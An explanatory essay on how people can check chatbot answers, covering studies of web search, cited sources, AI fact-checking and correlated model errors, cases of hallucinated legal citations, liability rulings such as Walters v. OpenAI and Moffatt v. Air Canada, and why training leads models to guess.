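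Researchers could test for complacency directly by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different error rates and recording how often they check answers over several weeks. The questions would need to range from trivial to high-stakes. People using a more accurate chatbot would be adapting sensibly if they stopped checking film release dates but kept checking medicine doses. If they stopped checking both, the remaining errors could still do serious harm.

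## Does checking lead people to the right answer?

Someone who checks an AI answer can still believe something false afterward. She may find a bad source, misread a good one, or ask another AI system that makes the same mistake. How often this happens depends on whether she searches the web, opens the links in the answer, or asks an AI system whether the answer is correct.

### Searching the web

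Schools, governments and social media companies often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five American experiments between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants saw popular news articles, usually within three days of publication, and judged whether each article's central claim was true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

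In every experiment, people who searched became more likely to believe false articles. In the first, the share of false articles that people rated as true rose from about 30% to 36%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Experiment | Change in belief in false articles | Change in belief in true articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
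| 3. Articles from experiment 2, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Searches recorded by a browser extension | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer to false. By the third experiment, fact-checkers had had months to publish corrections, but searching still raised belief in the false articles by about as much.

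Searching also raised belief in true articles, so part of the effect is a general shift towards believing articles, both true and false. Whether this does harm depends on how many of the articles people look up are false. Searching would create more correct beliefs than false ones if fewer than about 23% of the articles were false, based on the second experiment's figures, or fewer than about 56%, based on the first's. Most news is true, but people presumably search for the stories they already doubt, and more of those will be false.

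The fact-checkers often disagreed, which makes the size of the effect less certain. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles whose verdict did not depend on a single fact-checker, the results were in the same direction. But in two of the first four experiments, the effect on true-or-false ratings was no longer statistically significant.

### Why a search can mislead

Aslett and colleagues attribute the result to "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little reliable coverage. Low-quality sites copy false stories from each other, while reputable newspapers often ignore these stories and fact-checkers never review most of them. A reader who searches for such a story may find three sites that repeat it and mistake them for three independent confirmations.

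In the fifth experiment, the browser extension recorded people's Google results. People who looked up a false article saw at least one unreliable news site 38% of the time, compared with 15% for true articles. Searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites, and made no measurable difference among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because people's own search terms partly determined what they saw.

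One of the false articles claimed that COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates had left the United States facing an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used the full phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable news outlets had no reason to write about an engineered famine, so searching for the phrase turned up the sites that had invented or copied it.

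In about 9% of searches, people pasted in the whole headline or web address. Of these searches, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of the others. The gap remained when the researchers excluded the original article from the results (57% against 18%). People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline or address and saw more unreliable sites, so the advice to search seems to work worst for the people who most need help.

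These participants had only brief instructions. A course could teach them to search in their own words and to find out who runs a site, as in lateral reading, and the German lesson in searching slightly improved discernment. Searching can also work without a course. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search, and the average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But their initial ratings were also low, so many may have been confirming existing doubts.

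All these studies concern material that people published. Searching should work better on a chatbot's accidental hallucination, because no network of websites is repeating it. Searching will help less if the model learned the error from the web. A user who pastes a chatbot's sentence into a search engine also risks repeating the mistake of the people who searched for an "engineered famine".

### Opening the links in an answer

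A link saves the user from searching for a source, but the linked page may not support the claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, measured how often this happens. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and to compare each claim with the text of the pages its overview cited.

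The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%. Because an average overview contained about 13 claims, more than half of the overviews (58%) had at least one unsupported claim.

When two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98. But the researchers could not read cited posts and videos on social media, which may have supported some of the claims. If those posts and videos supported every doubtful claim in overviews that cited social media, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Unsupported claims can also still be true, and some weather forecasts counted as unsupported only because the cited page had changed by the time the researchers saved it.

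One overview described Artemis II, NASA's 2026 mission, as a crewed flight that orbits the Moon. The spacecraft actually loops around the Moon once and comes home, without entering orbit. A reader who skims the source to check will probably decide that it matches, because the page is about Artemis II and mentions the plan to go around the Moon. To catch the error, she has to look for the word "orbit", and then she will read that the spacecraft "will not land on the moon or even go into lunar orbit".

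Another overview listed AXS, a ticket-selling site, as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella music festival, but none of the pages it cited mentioned AXS. Unsupported claims like this are more common than contradicted ones and take longer to find, because the reader has to check every cited page, typically eight of them, rather than find one sentence that contradicts the claim. Even then, she will not know whether AXS sells the tickets without a separate search.

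### Links on health questions and in chatbots

Links did much worse on long health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions from HealthBench to Google in September 2026. HealthBench is a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with doctors' marking criteria. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that had citations, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation, so readers had no link to check.

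The difference from Xu and colleagues' 89% is probably due in large part to the questions. Trending searches are mostly short, and over half of them were about sport, whereas the health questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated situation. Agnoli and colleagues also used a different automatic checker, which was stricter than human readers, and adjusted their estimate for this.

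In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice. A parent who read them all would at least have learned that the advice came from somewhere else.

But checking the links would not have shown which overviews were medically sound. Overviews whose statements had more support in their sources scored no better against the doctors' criteria, and those without citations scored about as well as those with them. Most of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for leaving something out, and a reader who confirms every sentence of an answer can still miss that it omitted a warning.

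Chatbots with web search have similar weaknesses. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on topics such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They rated the cited websites using a published database of media reliability, then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the answers.

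| Assistant (second half of 2025) | Cited sources rated credible | Factual statements supported by a cited source | Factual statements supported by a credible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 85% | 75% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 74% | 72% |

Only 0.7% to 2.3% of sources, depending on the assistant, had a low credibility rating. The rest of the shortfall came from sources with mixed ratings. But when Qwen Chat cited at least one unreliable source, such sources supported about 60% of the factual statements in its answer. A user who checked those statements against the links would have found that they matched and become more confident in a false answer.

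Vykopal and colleagues also phrased half their prompts as if from a fact-checker and half as if from someone who already believed the claim. The believer's wording led GPT-4o to cite unreliable sources slightly more often (2.7% against 1.8%), though the difference could be due to chance. The other assistants changed even less. On this evidence, a user's wording affects a chatbot's sources less than it affected the results of the Google searches about the famine.

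### Asking an AI system for a verdict

Users can also ask a chatbot whether a claim is true. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

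The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that were correct, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses of it that the model matched. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro F1 is the average over the six ratings. A perfect score is 1. Models that relied on what they had learned in training scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models built to reason at length before answering gained just 0.06 on average, according to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately and Google's very little.

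The scores rose sharply when the researchers supplied evidence. They built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the few summaries closest to the claim. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average, and the best model's score went from 0.27 to 0.90.

However, the database included PolitiFact's article on the claim being tested, along with its verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the rating. The experiment therefore shows that chatbots can pass on a professional's judgement when somebody gives it to them. It gives little evidence about how well they handle claims that no professional has checked, where the user again faces a data void.

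The low scores also understate how well the models would serve an ordinary user. A model that rated a claim "Mostly True" when PolitiFact rated it "Half True" was marked wrong, even though the reader would have got roughly the right idea. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol do much better on simpler true-or-false tests.

### When two models make the same mistake

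*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A user who picks the two best chatbots may therefore be picking two that share mistakes. One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same web text, so two models could both still answer the forest question with Suriname. Even with web search, both may give the same wrong answer if they find the same outdated page.

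Suppose two models each answer 1,000 such questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about ten questions and give the same wrong answer on about three. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same hard questions, so that both are wrong on 50 (an invented figure), and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, or 30 questions.

| | Both right | Same wrong answer | Answers that are wrong when the models agree |
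|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 810 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Shared errors | 850 | 30 | 3.4% |

Asking the second model would still be worthwhile, because an answer on which the models agree would be wrong 3.4% of the time instead of 10%. But a user who assumed that the models' errors were independent would underestimate the chance that an agreed answer was wrong by a factor of about eight. The models would also disagree on 120 questions, and the user would need another source to settle those. Asking the second model for evidence that she can read herself would help her more than asking it for another answer.

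### Four weeks of checking with AI

People who get the right answer from an AI system may not learn to find it without help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 British and American adults over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the correct answer. After rating those items again, they judged new ones alone.

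Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who started with the right one kept it in 99%.

Those figures make the chatbot look better than it is, because the researchers tested it on 55 items before the study and removed the six it misjudged. Participants therefore discussed only items that the AI had previously got right, and anyone who simply followed it would have done very well. Outside the study, people who did the same would also have accepted the AI's errors.

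Participants' accuracy on new items they judged alone, straight after the chatbot session, was 15.3 percentage points lower in week four than at the start. Nearly all of the drop came from fake items, while accuracy on real items barely changed. This means participants got worse at telling real items from fake ones, and general suspicion cannot explain the drop.

It is less clear that people lost a lasting skill. Participants' accuracy at the start of a session, before they used the chatbot, was only 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, and that difference could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired or briefly dependent on the AI after using it, then partly recovered between sessions.

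The study also had no comparison group that practised without AI. Such a group might have declined too, out of boredom with a task that took 40 minutes each time. The results are good evidence that a month of occasional help from this chatbot did not make people better at judging news on their own, but much weaker evidence that it made them worse.

### Why questions may teach more than verdicts

A person who gets a verdict from a chatbot only has to accept it. If the chatbot instead asks who else has reported the story, or what looks odd about the shadows in a picture, she has to find a source or examine the picture herself. This gives her some practice in the steps she will have to take without the chatbot.

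To look for signs of this, Rani and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in each conversation, then compared the tactics with how well people judged fake items. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that participants tended to do better alone after conversations that guided them through the reasoning, and worse after ones that gave away the answer.

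The evidence for this is thin. Guided questions correlated with accuracy on new items straight afterwards (0.29), but the result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested so many tactics that one or two could have reached that level by luck. When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, they tended to do worse alone afterwards (a correlation of −0.42).

The researchers also didn't randomly assign anyone to a chatbot that asked questions. Guided questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with how well people judged fake items before talking to the chatbot in each session. People who were already good at spotting fakes may have given fuller replies, which led the chatbot to ask more questions. In that case, the questions reflected skill people already had rather than producing it.

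While the chatbot was still available, people who got more guided questions were slightly less accurate, although this too could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a chatbot designed to teach would leave more of its users wrong about the claim they were checking. Those errors would matter more to a parent with an injured child than to a student practising on old headlines.

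## What happens when users are made responsible in law

Knowing how to check a chatbot's answers is of little use to people who have no reason to check them. The law can give them a reason by penalising people who pass on a chatbot's errors, or by refusing to compensate people who believed them. Lawyers should respond to this better than almost anyone, because they are trained to judge sources, have access to databases of real cases, must check what they sign, and can be penalised if they don't. Their opponents also gain by finding their mistakes. If legal responsibility can't make lawyers check reliably, it is unlikely to make a carer check what a chatbot says about medicine doses.

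### Invented cases since *Mata v. Avianca*

A federal court in New York dealt with the best-known failure, *Mata v. Avianca*, in June 2023. A man was suing an airline over an injury, and the airline argued that he had missed a two-year deadline. His lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply, which cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned these, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge punished them for standing by the fake decisions as well as for citing them. Their client also lost his case. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Harboring No Hallucinations* that no binding decision had settled whether the deadline could be paused, so the lawyers had a real argument that they never made.

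Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected such cases since April 2025. His database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

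Most of the people on the list are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on October 12. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Entries involving a lawyer rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. The British barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents in the UK. When it reached 100 entries, people without lawyers accounted for 64% and lawyers for 18%, and the rest were mixed or unclear (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

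New cases may be declining. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged only 117 for the fourth, though that number will grow as the quarter ends and he finds more decisions. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. If he is right, users becoming more careful explains less of it.

Some evidence counts against his explanation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. The share of citations that were invented or attached to the wrong case name fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document and chose more obscure cases, which are harder to check. But the newest models tested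 were from late 2025, so the results can't rule out that later models caused the decline in 2026.

### Why the count is not a failure rate

The database shows that skill, duty and the threat of punishment do not prevent every failure. It can't show how often lawyers fail, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells software to lawyers, puts the rate at one documented hallucination for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. That figure makes the problem look smaller than it is, because the 41,000 include cases in which nobody used AI, and the count leaves out every fake that nobody caught.

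AI-writing detectors are too unreliable to compensate when users don't verify AI output. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a detector that flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Using a method calibrated on filings from Charlotin's database, the researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, up from almost none in 2022. About one in five federal complaints contains AI-generated text, according to The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*.

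The number of failures can rise even as lawyers become more careful. At the pace Vaquill recorded, 2026 would end with about 460 American cases involving lawyers, more than twice as many as in 2025. If lawyers also tripled the number of filings they wrote with AI (a hypothetical figure), their failure rate per filing would fall by about a quarter.

The larger number of self-represented people does not show that they are more careless than lawyers either. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that their share of new cases rose from a long-standing 11% or so to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They also have fewer means of checking. Liu and colleagues note that they lack subscriptions to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case.

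### How fake citations get past trained people

In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, a 2025 Oklahoma case that Rodriguez describes, a lawyer asked ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive. It altered his citations, and he did not check them. Eleven of his filings had problems, and the court counted 28 false or misleading citations, including 14 invented cases. When the court ordered him to explain himself at a hearing, he admitted what he had done. The court made the firms on his side repay the $23,495.90 that the other side's lawyers had spent dealing with the matter. A conscientious person could easily make the same mistake, because citations that were correct in one draft can be wrong in the next.

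Sullivan & Cromwell, one of America's most prestigious law firms, filed AI errors in court despite its formal safeguards. Its lawyers must take a course before they can use AI tools, and the course tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). On April 9, 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case with invented and misquoted authorities that its internal review had missed, Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* reports. Opposing lawyers noticed the errors. On April 18, a senior partner wrote to the judge to apologise and attached a list of 42 errors, according to Futurium's *Sullivan & Cromwell, 42 Citations, and the Layer Governance Can't Reach*. The partner wrote that the firm had reviewed its other filings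 in the case and found no more hallucinations. The lawyers had the skill to check and knew the rule, but people are most tempted to skip checks when a deadline is urgent.

Opponents and judges don't always catch errors that the author of a filing misses. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a dispute over a dog named Kyra in which two invented cases got into the court's order. One side's lawyer cited them again on appeal before the other side's lawyer noticed that they did not exist. In a Georgia divorce, a trial judge issued an order that the husband's lawyer had based on non-existent cases. By contrast, a California judge whom Rodriguez quotes was "at least intrigued" by the authorities in a brief, looked them up to learn more, and discovered that they were fake.

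### Whether sanctions and mandatory checks work

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets federal judges punish people who sign filings with baseless legal claims. Rodriguez argues that the rule has failed to deter lawyers from citing fake cases. The fines on individual lawyers in the decisions he collected ranged from $250 to $7,500. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of its 587 lawyer entries. The median was $3,000, and some of these amounts were payments of the other side's costs.

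Sums like these may be too small to persuade a purely self-interested lawyer to check her work. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours, which she values at $600 in total. If she cared only about a $3,000 fine, she would check only if skipping it carried more than a 20% chance of being fined. With a $110,000 penalty, the threshold would be about 0.5%. Courts have begun to impose penalties of that size. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the total reached $110,204 after someone deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they had supported, which the court called a cover-up.

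The calculation understates what lawyers have to lose, because they also risk their reputations and licences. But a penalty can only deter someone who thinks about it at the right moment. The lawyers in *Mata* did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that a precedent in one of his filings was made up, promised not to repeat the error, and then cited more non-existent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". Charlotin's explanation resembles automation complacency. "AI is just too good — but not perfect," he says in OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

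Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been honest sooner. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they asked to correct their filing. The prospect of leniency encourages lawyers to own up, which saves time, but does little to make them check beforehand.

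Other courts require a lawyer to disclose any use of AI or certify that somebody has verified the output. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that such certificates change nothing, since Rule 11 already makes lawyers vouch for their legal claims. That is plausible, but the growing number of cases does not prove it, because AI use was growing too. A fair test would compare courts that adopted a rule with similar courts that did not, before and after the change. Without such a test, the effect of sanctions and certificates remains unknown.

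The same article proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite, so that the court's computer could reject any citation without a matching document. This would stop most wholly invented cases without relying on anybody's diligence, but it would miss a real case that doesn't say what the lawyer claims. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems on subtler errors of this kind by planting mistakes in old briefs. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55% implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed by their makers as hallucination-free, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

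When users fail to check AI output as the law requires, other people often bear the consequences. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered his false citations, after already imposing sanctions that ended the case. Internet For Lawyers reports that a lawyer's brief in a New Mexico murder appeal included witnesses who did not exist and made-up testimony from at least one real witness. The court fined the lawyer, but it was his client's conviction that was at stake.

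### Consultants

Management consultants also sell careful research, and some of their reports have cited invented sources. In 2025 Deloitte delivered an A$439,000 report to an Australian government department. According to Cole's *Why Do AI Models Hallucinate?*, it misspelled a real judge's name, attributed invented quotations to her, and cited nonexistent academic papers. EY withdrew a report in May 2026 after readers found that 16 of its 27 citations were fabricated, misattributed or broken. The next month, KPMG withdrew a report on AI (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*) after an outside analysis could confirm only five of its 45 citations.

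Three reports are too few to show how often consultants make such errors. But these firms have staff and money, as well as a reputation to protect, and outsiders could have found the mistakes by looking up the references. Consultants also have less to fear than lawyers, since no judge reads their work and no opponent has to answer it.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Ordinary users have no professional duty to check a model's answers, so the question is who bears the loss when a false answer does harm. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights commentator who had sued OpenAI for defamation. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. After several failed attempts, it produced a fictitious summary in which Walters was accused of embezzlement.

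The court gave three independent reasons (Tedone, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, 2026). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, such a reader would have noticed warnings in ChatGPT's terms of use and in the output itself, contradictions, and other red flags. Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the claim (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025).

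The court also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault and could not recover damages. The law firm Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, says it defeated the negligence claim by showing that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations and took great care to warn users about those that remained. By this account, the warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of fault, but alongside its work on the model.

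The ruling fits the facts well. A sceptical journalist did not believe the false answer or publish it, so Walters suffered little harm. The ruling would fit much less well if thousands of people had read the claim at the top of a search page and believed it, as James Keene alleges happened in his case. Most readers would not know the subject as Riehl did, and few would open the source. A single trial court also made the decision, and other courts need not follow it.

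### Rulings that went against companies

A Canadian tribunal, by contrast, saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that he could have read that page, and that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

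laoujin (2026), in *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people*, calls this "the cleanest one-slide story" about liability for chatbots, but it proves less than that suggests. It was a small claim that binds no other court, and the conversation took place in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have worked quite differently from today's. The tribunal's reasoning also depends on the airline having spoken about its own fares. A customer has good reason to think that an airline knows its own policy, whereas OpenAI has no special knowledge of a lawsuit in another state.

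Defamation law can also work differently outside the United States. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated Grok's statement as xAI's own and ordered the company to stop spreading it. An injunction is a narrower remedy than damages, but it applies to the model's output and so protects people who would never have checked the claim.

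### Literacy and product liability in EU law

European Union law makes organisations responsible for some users' skills. Under Article 4 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, companies that provide or use AI systems must do their best to ensure that staff and others operating the systems for them have "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The measures should reflect those people's knowledge and the setting where they use the system. Sullivan & Cromwell's compulsory course is the kind of measure intended. The article does not require a company to train its customers or to show that anyone's judgement has improved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this limited duty with a requirement that governments and the Commission itself encourage training, because it thought a uniform rule burdened smaller companies.

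The new Product Liability Directive puts responsibility on manufacturers. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so someone who ignored an obvious reason to check an AI system's output might receive less.

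The directive leaves large gaps for false answers. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted personal data. It does not cover a damaged reputation or purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Walters or Air Canada's customer. Its preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. A company whose chatbot gave a wrong medicine dose might argue that the dose, too, was only information. The patient would reply that the software was defective because it produced the dose. Courts have not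 yet decided between these views.

### Warning about a defect and removing it

Product-safety law has long distinguished between designing a danger out of a product and warning people about it. Engineers try first to remove the hazard, then to shield people from it, and rely on warnings only for what is left. Similarly, under the American Law Institute's summary of US product liability law, a warning does not excuse a manufacturer for leaving a significant risk in place if it could reasonably have adopted a safer design.

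The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic fitted a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel, despite a label on the tyre warning against it, and the tyre exploded. The court still upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, because rival companies already made tyres with a stronger edge that would have reduced the danger. It reasoned that people can overlook or forget a warning, so the label did not make the tyre safe. The EU directive's preamble similarly says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

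By this reasoning, a notice that a chatbot may be wrong would not excuse an error that a competent developer could have removed at reasonable cost. It could still protect the developer if no practical design would have prevented the error. The comparison with tyres is imperfect because strengthening a tyre's edge rarely makes the tyre worse in other ways, while a model that avoids errors by declining more questions becomes less useful. A court would have to count those lost answers as a drawback of the safer design.

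### Whether a disclaimer should shift the burden

The best argument for letting warnings count in a company's defence is that chatbots could otherwise become much less useful. If a company had to pay for every false sentence, it might block questions about medicine, law or living people, including those the model usually answers correctly. Users also decide what to do with an answer, and a company can't know whether someone wants a legal citation for a court filing or out of curiosity. AEI (2025), a post on an American think tank's website, adds that the *Walters* ruling gives companies a reason to warn users repeatedly and to invest in reducing errors.

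That holds only while courts require both. Suppose fixing an error would cost a company $1 million and prevent $3 million of harm to users. If the company, as the least-cost avoider, had to pay for the harm, it would fix the error. If a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen removed its liability, it could leave the error in place and save the $1 million, unless it feared losing customers.

General warnings also give users little protection. The same notice appears under right and wrong answers, so users can't tell from it which ones to check. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon did not lower people's trust in false health information. Judges, who can end a lawyer's career, have given lawyers far stronger warnings than any chatbot user receives, yet some lawyers still cite invented cases in their filings.

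A disclaimer is least fair to people who never used the chatbot. Walters and Keene accepted no terms and had no chance to check the chatbot's answer before a stranger read it. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports that an outside brief in the *Walters* case warned against giving AI companies immunity for such answers. A court could accept that a warning binds the user who saw it and still let the person described in the answer sue.

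Specific warnings deserve more weight than general ones. If a chatbot displayed a warning that it had not found a case in any legal database, a lawyer who cited the case anyway would have little excuse. Such a warning would shift responsibility to the user when the user could do something about the problem, but the developer would first have to build a model that gave the warning in the right cases.

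## How far training can make models truthful

A chatbot can warn a lawyer that it found no record of a case only if its developer has trained it to notice such gaps and mention them. Most training has instead encouraged models to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Models learn by imitating text, which doesn't teach them facts the text seldom mentions, and developers then compare models using tests in which a guess scores better than "I don't know".

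### Facts that follow no pattern

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, works well for anything that follows a pattern, such as spelling or grammar, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model that has read thousands of sentences containing "was born on" has learned that a date comes next, and it will produce a plausible date even for someone whose birthday it never saw. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

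To estimate how often this happens, the researchers use an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a model's training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of a birthday that appears only once. Turing's method takes the share of items seen exactly once in a sample as an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If somebody asks about another birthday of the kind the text mentions, there is about a 20% chance that the model never saw it, and a random guess will almost always be wrong. For arbitrary facts like these,

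hallucination rate after pretraining ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once,

where ≳ means "at least roughly". The model may well have memorised the 200 birthdays it saw once. They matter because they show how many others the text left out. Country capitals appear in the text again and again, and models rarely get them wrong.

A more general result connects writing statements to judging them. Any model that can write statements can also sort them, if a researcher labels a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for an even mix of true statements and random false ones,

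error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting.

If a model would misclassify 10% of statements about birthdays when sorting true from false, at least about 20% of the birthday statements it writes will be wrong. This result applies to calibrated models, as pretrained models usually are, and to questions with many more wrong answers than right ones. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, so cleaning up the text would not be enough to stop hallucinations, although the errors in real text make them more common.

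The word "fact" has a narrow meaning in this kind of theory. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper, examines the version that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, in which a fact is anything the source documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia still ranked Suriname first for forest per inhabitant, a model that repeated this would be wrong but would not be hallucinating.

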